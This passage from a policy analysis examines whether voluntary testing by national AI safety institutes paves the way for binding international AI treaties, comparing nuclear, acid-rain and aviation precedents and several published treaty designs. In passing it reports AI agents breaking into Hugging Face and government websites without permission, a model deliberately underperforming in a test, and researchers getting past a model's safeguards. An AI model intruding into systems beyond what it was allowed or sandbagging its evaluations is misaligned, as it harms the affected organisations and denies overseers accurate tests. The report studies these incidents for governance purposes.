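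In the first stage, the inspectors would have real work, and members wouldn't have to restrict their own companies while other countries didn't restrict theirs. The United States and China could still stay out for decades, so the treaty should at least require its members to meet after three years and decide whether to start applying the limits without them.

### Moving staff and methods into the treaty body

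Under the 1996 resolution, the test-ban commission will report at the first conference of the treaty's members on whether the verification system is ready, then hand over its property, obligations and functions to the permanent organisation. It will close when the conference ends. An AI commission could use almost the same wording.

Getting the institutes' work into the commission would take more effort. Under the 1996 resolution, the new commission had to take over the seismologists' third test so that the data wouldn't stop. An AI commission could take over the Network's joint exercises in the same way and turn them into graded tests for laboratories. It could use the Network's guidance as the first draft of the testing manual and adopt the British institute's Inspect software along with it. The commission should then control its own version, so that no single institute could change the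 treaty's methods.

The commission could hire staff on three years' unpaid leave from their institutes, with a right to return. They shouldn't all leave at once, because losing 20 testers would weaken even the British institute, the laboratory the treaty would most depend on. If the commission could hire only citizens of signatory states, as the test-ban commission does, it couldn't hire American experts unless the United States signed.

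Some of what the national institutes have would not transfer to the commission. Governments may refuse to release test questions that draw on classified knowledge, in which case the commission would have to write its own. CAISI's agreements with developers are with the US government, and a developer could decline to sign a new one with an international body. Until the treaty gave it a right to test models, the commission could practise on open-weight ones.

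## Whether voluntary testing leads to binding verification or replaces it

A preparatory commission needs a signed treaty, and no government has yet signed one that limits AI training or releases. Meanwhile, the institutes test models by invitation and compare their methods. Some expect this voluntary work to make a treaty easier to reach, while others expect it to reduce the pressure that might have led to one.

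### The case for starting without a treaty

After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that institutes should not wait for political agreement, which will be slow. It said they can already adopt common formats for reporting incidents and exchange test methods, even if their governments are on bad terms.

The Future Society, a non-profit, had made a similar case in *Safer together*, an article written before the Network's first meeting in 2024. Its most practical idea is mutual recognition, under which each institute accepts the others' test results. A developer would then have a reason to want common rules, because it could take one test instead of ten. The institutes would also have to make sure their partners' tests were good, which is much of what a system of designated laboratories needs.

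In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) made the more modest claim that the Network's members could agree on what a good "safety framework" contains, even though the Network doesn't set standards. Safety frameworks are documents in which companies describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The institutes could also develop ways to check that companies follow their frameworks. Adan and colleagues would leave governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, so this work wouldn't give a treaty its threshold for acceptable risk.

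Voluntary work also lets institutes make mistakes before a treaty depends on that work, as the British institute did in its containment accident of July 2026. Negotiators can move faster if the methods already exist, as the test-ban negotiators did when scientists had a verification design ready before the talks began.

### How acid-rain monitoring became part of a treaty

The best environmental precedent is EMEP, the European programme that tracks air pollution across borders. In the late 1960s Scandinavian scientists suspected that sulphur from British and German chimneys was acidifying their lakes. Proving it required measurements from many countries. The OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries, ran a joint study from 1972, and EMEP began in 1977 with members from both sides of the Cold War.

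Countries ran their own measuring stations but used common methods. A Norwegian institute sent laboratories identical samples to see whether they got the same results. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow then combined the measurements with weather data and emissions figures to estimate how much of the sulphur that fell on each country came from each of the others.

EMEP became part of a treaty in stages:

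- In 1979 governments signed a convention on long-range air pollution. It made EMEP its technical arm but set no limits on emissions.
- In 1984 a separate protocol made the European members share EMEP's costs.
- In 1985 a third agreement required its members to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

The first binding cut came eight years after the voluntary programme began. Later agreements set a different limit for each country, based partly on EMEP's calculations.

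EMEP is good evidence that a voluntary programme can go on to do a treaty's technical work, but the AI institutes start from a worse position. Governments from both Cold War blocs had asked for a monitoring programme in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, whereas China does not take part in the Network. EMEP's data also didn't persuade every government, since Britain took part in the monitoring but stayed out of the 1985 agreement.

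EMEP also has no right to inspect anything. It relies on the emissions figures that governments report, but because polluted air crosses borders, it can compare those figures with measurements from stations in neighbouring countries. A hidden training run produces nothing similar that neighbouring countries could measure.

Voluntary measures have not led to binding verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories to build confidence. These declarations are voluntary in practice, and talks on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001.

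### The case that voluntary work takes a treaty's place

US Senator Bernie Sanders said at an AI safety event in September 2026, "We need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry," according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Sanders was talking about companies' own standards, but much of his argument applies to government institutes too.

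Voluntary testing lets a government under pressure to control AI say that experts at its institute are already testing the models. The developer can say the same, though neither has accepted an obligation. The institute needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model, so its staff have a reason to be careful about what they publish. The longer voluntary testing continues, the more normal its temporary terms seem, including who takes part.

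Voluntary terms can also weaken before anyone signs them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before its release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The request shrank by two-thirds even though it was voluntary, which should have made it easier to ask for more time.

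Both views could be partly right. Suppose that without voluntary work a treaty has a 20% chance of being signed, and that an unprepared treaty has a 30% chance of working. Voluntary testing lowers the first figure to 15% because governments feel less pressure, but doubles the second to 60%. The chance of ending up with a treaty that works rises from

0.20 × 0.30 = 6% to 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%.

On these invented figures, voluntary testing would do harm only if it cut the chance of a treaty by more than half. Critics therefore need to show that it causes more than some complacency, and supporters need to show that it is useful for verification.

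### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

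1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

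The third layer comes closest to treaty verification. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that have little in common. The reports go to the company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If a board ignored a bad report, no other government would have grounds for complaint, because no state has promised anything.

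The accord could still help a later treaty. Companies that let auditors in will have to keep records, and a treaty body could use those records and hire some of the auditors. Companies could take a useful first step by also giving the audit reports to CAISI. As it stands, an American president who wants to refuse a treaty can say that outside experts already check the leading companies.

### A standards authority run by the developers

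OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release.

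Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

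The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The planned authority would have no government oversight, so it would copy FINRA's funding without the law that gives FINRA its power.

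The companies had wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which also relays The Information, says the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. If that is right, the authority began as a replacement for regulation the companies had asked for. It could still lead to regulation if the White House later adopts the standards.

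Some members of the working group think that CAISI lacks the resources for all the testing needed and want the authority to add to its tests, but they haven't decided how the two would divide the work. The group's candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, though it hadn't approached everyone on its list. The authority would thus compete with the institutes and a future treaty body for the same few specialists, probably with much more money.

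It would also leave gaps, because the group doesn't expect to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models at first. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Companies that agree with their rivals to delay products may need such an exemption, so even a private authority may depend on the government's help.

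The authority's certificates could show a treaty body which tests a developer had run. But they would be evidence from an interested party, since the companies being checked would pay for the checks, so they couldn't show that the United States was keeping its promises.

### What has happened since 2024

| Question | What has happened | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Have joint exercises produced shared standards? | One guide to automated tests, with no pass marks | Preparation, weakly |
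| Has any institute gained legal powers? | Only the EU's member has such powers behind it, and they came from a law that owed nothing to the Network | Neither |
| Has the Network's remit grown? | Its purpose has narrowed to measurement, though it plans to cover AI agents | Replacement |
| Have developers kept giving access? | Mostly, but Britain missed at least one major release | Replacement, weakly |

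The Network completed its guide 20 months after its first meeting, which is fairly quick for ten members. The guide's rules on record-keeping and repeated runs would suit a treaty, but the members left out most of the subjects on which a treaty would be hardest to apply.

The European Union's legal powers don't support the preparation view. The European Commission, whose AI Office belongs to the Network, can now compel a developer to let it evaluate a model. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which created this power, in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit launched the Network, so the Network's voluntary testing can't have led to it.

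Australia is a better case. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for those that don't. A new regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian institute would supply the technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There is no draft law yet, and the government hasn't said which models the rules would cover.

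Existing institutes may have made this proposal easier to write, but they probably didn't prompt it. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website without permission. A review of the incident came out on the same day as the proposal. Like the British MPs, the Australian government wants to keep testing separate from enforcement, so an institute can become more important to binding rules without gaining any powers of its own.

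The Network has instead narrowed its remit. Its original mission was "to promote the safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI", but since its renaming in 2025 it has focused on measurement. A narrow remit isn't necessarily bad for treaty work. The test-ban scientists had one too, but theirs was to specify a monitoring system.

The 2026 dispute over Britain's access to new models ended with its institute testing them again. Companies have usually cooperated when they were free to, and OpenAI has continued to supply models before release. But the White House's review framework is confidential, as ARI complained, so outsiders often can't tell what a company has promised or whether it has broken that promise.

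On 22 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and perhaps an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chatham House counts 20 countries. Seven weeks later, President Macron of France announced a voluntary declaration, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which stresses that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

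Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the declaration on AI safety and security (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The tests should cover misuse and loss of control, and a public directory would list results that aren't sensitive. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed.

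The shift from mandatory testing to "some" voluntary testing in seven weeks looks like replacement. But companies could hardly have demanded a law on governments' behalf, and the states that signed in Paris can still pursue one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting, offered the expertise of Britain's institute, and said he would put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 group of large economies includes China and the United States, and if Britain asks them only to endorse the Paris text, the critics will have a stronger case.

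### Three sizes of membership

The official announcement of the ten members' first meeting in 2024 called them the "initial" members, but two years later they are still the only ones. The United States already belongs, so including both leading AI powers means adding China and keeping the United States interested.

| Members | Main advantage | Main weakness | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current ten | They already test together, and some share intelligence | China has no reason to trust the results | Secret tests among allies |
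| The ten and China | Both leading powers would help to write the methods | Members and companies would share less | Sensors, chip counts and general test methods |
| All states | Countries without advanced models would have a say | Decisions would be slow, and few countries have expert testers | Approving rules and sharing costs |

Adan and colleagues suggest three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and see everything the group shares. Associates would join working groups without a vote, and observers would advise on particular projects. Chinese scientists, university centres and research organisations could join as associates or observers. The British and American institutes would probably hold permanent places in the secretariat, with one to three others rotating.

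Tiered membership would get Chinese engineers into some of the meetings soon, and the Americans might accept that. But it is a poor basis for a treaty, because China would have no vote on the methods used to judge its own models, while the United States, its main rival, would have a permanent seat. Soviet scientists, by contrast, joined the technical work on the test ban as equals.

Wider membership also has drawbacks. Companies may be less willing to sign testing agreements if more governments will see the results, and some hacking tests involve classified information. *Safer together* considers having an organisation such as the UN or OECD run the Network's secretariat. That would bring legal immunity and a way to share costs according to countries' wealth, but decisions would be slower and the most advanced models might get less attention.

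The Atlantic Council puts more weight on inclusion. Tests designed in a few countries can miss how a model behaves in other languages and societies, so the Council favours regional networks that contribute to a common minimum standard. This is a good plan for testing products used worldwide, but it would help less with verifying the example treaty's limit on training runs, since most countries have no data centre large enough to exceed it.

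The sensible course is to use different memberships for different jobs. The current ten members could continue their secret tests, while a new working group on sensors and chip counts gave China the same vote as the United States. The Network had no formal procedure for admitting members in 2024, and its founders could set up such a group by simple agreement, but the United States has not consented.

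### Whether it will take a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better-designed summits will produce binding rules. The United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through international agreements. China can't accept outside access to confidential model parameters and training methods. According to the paper, rapid progress may have to wait until a disaster makes inaction untenable.

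They don't claim that any disaster will do. The financial crisis of 2008 led to new international banking rules, but the COVID-19 pandemic produced little lasting machinery for the next emergency. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if:

- nobody can deny what happened;
- it hurts all the major powers about equally;
- the experts in the field already have the public's trust;
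- organisations that can coordinate a response already exist.

The incidents of 2026 met few of these conditions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a safety test, and also got into Australian and American government sites. The incidents were alarming but did limited damage and mostly embarrassed companies from one country. Australia proposed a law in response, while the United States relied on voluntary measures even though its federal agencies were among the victims.

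Governments can adopt a treaty much faster when preparatory work has already been done. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they took only five months to adopt a convention that obliges states to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines, which the drafters turned into a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues give a similar example from environmental law. American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down a group of greenhouse gases years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016.

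But the Chernobyl convention gave no one the right to inspect a reactor, and the Additional Protocol, which did widen inspection rights, took six years to agree. After an AI crisis, states might similarly agree within months to report incidents but take much longer to agree to inspections of data centres. The inspection clauses are therefore the part of an AI treaty that most needs drafting and testing in advance.

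Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal roles in a crisis, with money and with triggers defined beforehand. In the first days, prepared institutes could:

1. rerun the failed system in a sealed environment to find out what caused the accident;
2. test whether other developers' models would do the same;
3. tell governments which systems to restrict and which are safe enough to leave running;
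4. give negotiators a testing manual that has already been through trials.

The first task matters most, because arguments over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation much harder. The British institute did something like this when it studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the institute's own accident. But China might dismiss an investigation run only by Western institutes, especially if the crisis hurt China and involved an American model. And if the crisis began inside an institute's own test, as the British accident did, someone else would need to investigate. A group that included Chinese testers from the start could help with both problems.

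A crisis could also make matters worse, because a government that feared losing a war might drop its existing limits instead of accepting new ones. It therefore makes sense to prepare for a crisis, but not to rely on one to produce a treaty.

### What would settle the argument

A new law wouldn't by itself show that voluntary testing leads to binding verification, because an accident might have prompted the law anyway. A better test is how governments use the institutes' work once developers can no longer refuse testing. If voluntary testing prepares the way for binding rules, we would expect a country with an institute to pass a law that requires developers to submit their models and bases decisions on the institute's tests or the Network's methods. If it replaces binding rules, we would expect governments to accept companies' own audits instead.

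Suppose you think the two views equally likely today. You expect such a law somewhere among the Network's members by the end of 2028 with a probability of 60% if the first view is right and 15% if the second is. If the law appears, the chance that the first view is right rises to

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%.

If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.85) = 32%. The EU's AI Act wouldn't count, since it came before the Network.

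Australia's final law may provide the first evidence on this question. It could require tests by the national AI safety institute, or it could accept a certificate from the companies' new authority as "independent evaluation". Accepting the certificate would be the clearest sign so far that voluntary arrangements are replacing public ones.

An international treaty is a harder test of whether voluntary work leads to verification, and it would need China's participation. The American and Chinese governments have talked about exchanging test methods. If they adopt a common method and then let each other's specialists use it on an important model or in an important data centre, voluntary work will have led to something close to verification. If they are still exchanging only documents after several more rounds of talks and another serious accident, the critics will probably have been right that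 voluntary testing replaces binding verification.

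## Published designs for an international AI testing agency

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for international AI bodies, and more have appeared since. The detailed designs differ on what the AI safety institutes should do. In one, the institutes' judgment could halt a training run, while in another a new agency would do almost everything itself.

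### A treaty run by the institutes

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give the institutes the most power. Their treaty is "conditional" because a company could train a model above a set amount of computation only if it passed three audits:

1. A model audit looks for dangerous abilities. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
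2. A security audit checks whether the company can protect the model from theft.
3. A governance audit examines how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar when it interviews workers at nuclear plants.

Accredited private firms could do the second and third audits. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they use. An international body might inspect data centres to reduce suspicion between states.

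The paper gives no figure for the limit, which the institutes would set and revise. It is also inconsistent about who could stop a run. The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but under the detailed recommendations they would only judge whether the risk was unacceptable, and governments would have to ensure the work stopped. The second version is better, because it keeps testing separate from enforcement and an institute couldn't force its own government to do anything. But Scholefield and colleagues set out no procedure for cases where a government lets the run continue or two institutes disagree.

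They address the objection that tests can't prove a model safe, a point the British institute itself made in 2024. They would add the other two audits and let institutes demand a "safety case", in which the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the risk is below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, want serious damage to a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so for now a safety case would rest largely on the same tests.

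Another objection is that governments won't sign a treaty like this. Scholefield and colleagues concede that governments may act only after AI has caused real harm. In the meantime, Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents, accept security audits and check their cloud customers, none of which requires a treaty. They also think a share in AI's benefits, or better terms of trade, could persuade states to join.

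The design has a more serious problem with neutrality. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. CAISI would judge American models and a Chinese institute would judge Chinese ones. Each government would have to trust its rival's testers in the cases it cared about most, and nobody would check those testers.

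### How low to set the limit

Earlier proposals differ on how much training compute should trigger controls. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25, which is 10,000 times higher. The example treaty's limit is 10^27.

The choice determines how hard the inspectors' job is. At the speeds assumed earlier, a state needs about 79,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, about 790 to reach 10^25, and 79 to reach 10^24. A single chip could reach 10^21 in 29 days. Inspectors have a fair chance of noticing 79,000 chips missing from a country's accounts, but 79 chips fit into ten servers, which smugglers could move in one truck.

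All of the designs involve a tradeoff in where to set the limit on training computation. A low limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous, while a high limit is easier to verify but may leave out the models people worry about. The tradeoff gets harder each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The limit would have to fall to keep up, and inspectors would then have to detect training runs that use fewer chips.

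Some proposals set a second, higher limit, above which only one joint international laboratory could train models. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory. That seems wise, since even a laboratory that answered to every government would need outsiders to test its models.

### A new agency with its own staff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. The drafters describe the text as illustrative and its numbers as best guesses.

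A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it to the agency beforehand and hand over all the training code. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The agency could also demand copies of the model saved during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

The agency would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. At 40% of full speed, a group of exactly 16 would need

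10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds,

or five years, to reach the banned level. The drafters' two numbers therefore fit together well, because one small unmonitored group would be too slow to be worth using. A cheat would have to link several of them, which the draft also forbids.

The draft's voting rules are unusually bold. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, would each have a seat on the agency's 15-member council but no veto. A majority could send inspectors into either country over its objections. The agency's head could also tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, before the council voted. These rules address vetoes and delay, the two faults that did the most harm in the nuclear cases, but they also give the United States and China good reasons not to sign.

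The institutes are not among the agency's organs. Its planned staff divisions would track chips, check what the chips are doing and control research, but none is explicitly assigned model testing. Somebody would still have to judge whether a half-trained model's abilities were "worrisome", and the people who know how to do that work for companies, institutes and a few non-profits. Letting the agency approve institutes as designated laboratories would require few other changes to the draft.

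A later agreement, proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, would limit the international body mainly to coordination. The United States, China and perhaps other leading members would do most of the verification with their own intelligence agencies. The two powers would probably find this easier to accept. But smaller countries would have to trust the great powers' findings, and evidence from spies is hard to show to countries that question them.

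### The aviation model

The main alternative to copying the IAEA is to copy the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety. National authorities license airlines and certify planes, and ICAO audits whether each authority does its job rather than inspecting aircraft itself.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't punish anyone, but other countries act on what it finds. In June 2015 it publicly flagged serious faults in the way Thailand licensed its airlines. That December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand had to check its airlines again before ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. This pressure worked without a Security Council vote because airlines want to land in other countries, and those countries can refuse them.

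Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, an International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulator met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, including products with uncertified AI in their supply chain. Countries that couldn't yet monitor their own developers could ask the organization to do it for them.

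This design has a large advantage over the nuclear model because the international auditors wouldn't need to see a company's parameters or training methods. They would read the regulator's files and watch it work, so an American company would show its secrets only to American officials. The institutes would fit in easily as the technical arms of their national regulators, a role the Australian government and the British MPs already propose.

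However, the auditors would have to notice when a regulator was only pretending to enforce the rules. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, describes how small concessions could add up to this. Under pressure from developers and local officials, a regulator lets a company under-report one training run, then accepts one test in which the model performed badly on purpose. The essay contrasts this with democracies, where regulators can enforce rules that the government finds inconvenient, but American officials had little trouble getting CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

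Aviation has had a similar failure. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane after the second crash, two days before the United States did. The American authority was among the most respected in the world and would probably have done well in an audit of its procedures.

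An AI organisation could protect itself by retesting some of the models that a national regulator had passed. If one in five of them should have failed, retesting ten chosen at random would find at least one bad decision with a probability of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Designated institutes in other countries could do the retests, but then the company would have to show its model to foreigners after all.

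The larger difficulty is that the penalty works only on products that cross borders. International flights have to land in other countries, but a country can train a model at home and never sell it. Exclusion from foreign markets would badly hurt OpenAI or Google but wouldn't affect an army, and air safety rules don't cover military aircraft either. The aviation model therefore suits the example treaty's release rule but does little to enforce its limit on training.

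It also assumes there is a regulator to audit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several agencies in both the United States and China have partial responsibility for frontier AI, and that neither country has a settled system for governing it as a matter of national security. The United States therefore has no clear agency for an auditor to certify today.

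In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls on Congress to create the missing American regulator. It would review the security risks of advanced models, have legal emergency powers, and work towards recognising allies' results. Critics would say that companies or politicians would capture such an agency, but Rasser answers that this is already happening without one. The order that shut down Anthropic's two models in June reportedly began when Amazon researchers found a way round the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. It is still unclear whether anyone else checked the claim. Rasser's agency would be a sensible first part of a system modelled on aviation, but recognition among allies would leave out China.

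### Whether the two leading powers have a reason to agree

All these designs assume that the United States and China could both want a limit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

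An invented example shows what the first claim depends on. Suppose that each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that holds back while the other races gets nothing. If racing alone is worth only 2 points, because a hurried project may go wrong even for the winner, then each country's best choice depends on the chance p that the other holds back. Holding back pays if

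3p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 50%. Verification is then very valuable, since its purpose is to give each side good grounds for believing that p is high. But if racing alone is worth 4 points, racing is the better choice at every value of p, and good inspectors can't change that by themselves. There would have to be a penalty for cheating, or a longer relationship that both sides wanted to protect.

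The argument is mostly about how much a lead in AI is worth. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. Someone who expects the winner to gain lasting dominance will score racing alone at 4 points or more, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of the system will score it well below 2. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has built such a system yet.

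A weaker agreement might be possible despite this disagreement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers one that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. That requirement is almost the same as the example treaty's first rule. Each country could keep developing AI but would get some warning of what the other was doing. The article concedes that a leader who expects a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

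The same article warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Each extra measure reveals more about the other side's work, and better software for analysing the readings finds more secrets as well as more violations. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept, rather than by calculation. The treaty they eventually agreed did not cover underground tests.

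### Verification research outside the institutes

Most of these designs need tools that don't exist yet, and some people would have a body other than an institute develop them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the United States should do if it put the development of human-level AI under direct government control. One of her seven recommendations is a separate verification project in a Department of Energy national laboratory, so that the government could still choose an international agreement if racing proved too dangerous.

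Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that researchers at Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and treaty verification, could study how to detect an unauthorised training run from its energy use or find undeclared data centres from a distance. Nvidia would work under a defence contract to help design chips that enforce rules automatically, for example by not running without a licence or by blocking connection to a large cluster. She cites an estimate that concerted work could produce a convincing prototype of one kind of rule-enforcing device in about 18 months. The project would need less secrecy than the AI development, so foreign researchers could take part.

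Unlike the institutes, a laboratory like Sandia has decades of experience with sensors and similar problems in nuclear treaties. But Sandia also designs parts of American nuclear weapons, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a sensor from there unless their own engineers could take it apart. They would more readily accept work from Australia's proposed research programme or from the joint research that Shih and colleagues discuss.

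The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress. IFP gives CAISI the separate task of working with defence and intelligence agencies to protect models' parameters from theft.

### What governments and companies have asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing. The leaders of Norway and Finland and 19 others signed it. They want qualified outside evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to build on what exists and to "explore" creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

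Under this wording, the institution would make verification possible but might not carry it out. It could call a meeting when a model became too capable, but the leaders didn't ask for it to have the power to stop the model. They don't mention the institutes or their Network, though they do want every region to have "trusted evaluation".

The published list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The call remains open to others, which may be why some press reports give a higher number. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States didn't. The call has wide support, but none from the five permanent members of the Security Council, the states that could block or build such an institution.

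In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The American government has since agreed to a dialogue and "joint guardrails" with China, so it seems to object to international organisations rather than to every agreement. That favours a bilateral arrangement over any of the designs with a council and a secretariat.

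Of the governments discussed here, only Britain's gives an institute a leading role, in its plan to act as an honest broker. But neither that plan nor Britain's agenda for the G20 in 2027 yet includes a treaty, inspection rights or a role for other countries' institutes.

The UN already has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it, but neither could test a model or enter a data centre. Members will have an early opportunity to take up the September call at a UN meeting set for 15 December 2026.

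In October, scientists called for containment standards and an incident register. Neither would require a right to inspect, and national AI safety institutes could help with both.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies used the systems. This proposal went further than any of the designs above. OpenAI's current plan, for an industry standards authority, is much more modest.

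### The designs side by side

| | Conditional treaty | Certification | New agency | US laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Scholefield and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Legal basis | Treaty | Agreed standards, backed by national trade rules | Treaty | Decision of the US government |
| Who tests models | Institutes and other public bodies | National regulators | The agency | Nobody; it develops tools |
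| Who inspects | Perhaps an international body | International auditors check the regulators | The agency | Nobody yet |
| Who decides | Institutes judge the risk, governments enforce | The organisation certifies, states restrict trade | The agency and its 15-member council | The US government |
| China | Must join, as must the United States | Certified on the same terms as others | Permanent council seat without a veto | Possible party to a later agreement |
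| First step | Incident reports, security audits, checks on cloud customers | Countries set up regulators that meet the standards | States declare their chips within 120 days | Start a project at a laboratory such as Sandia |

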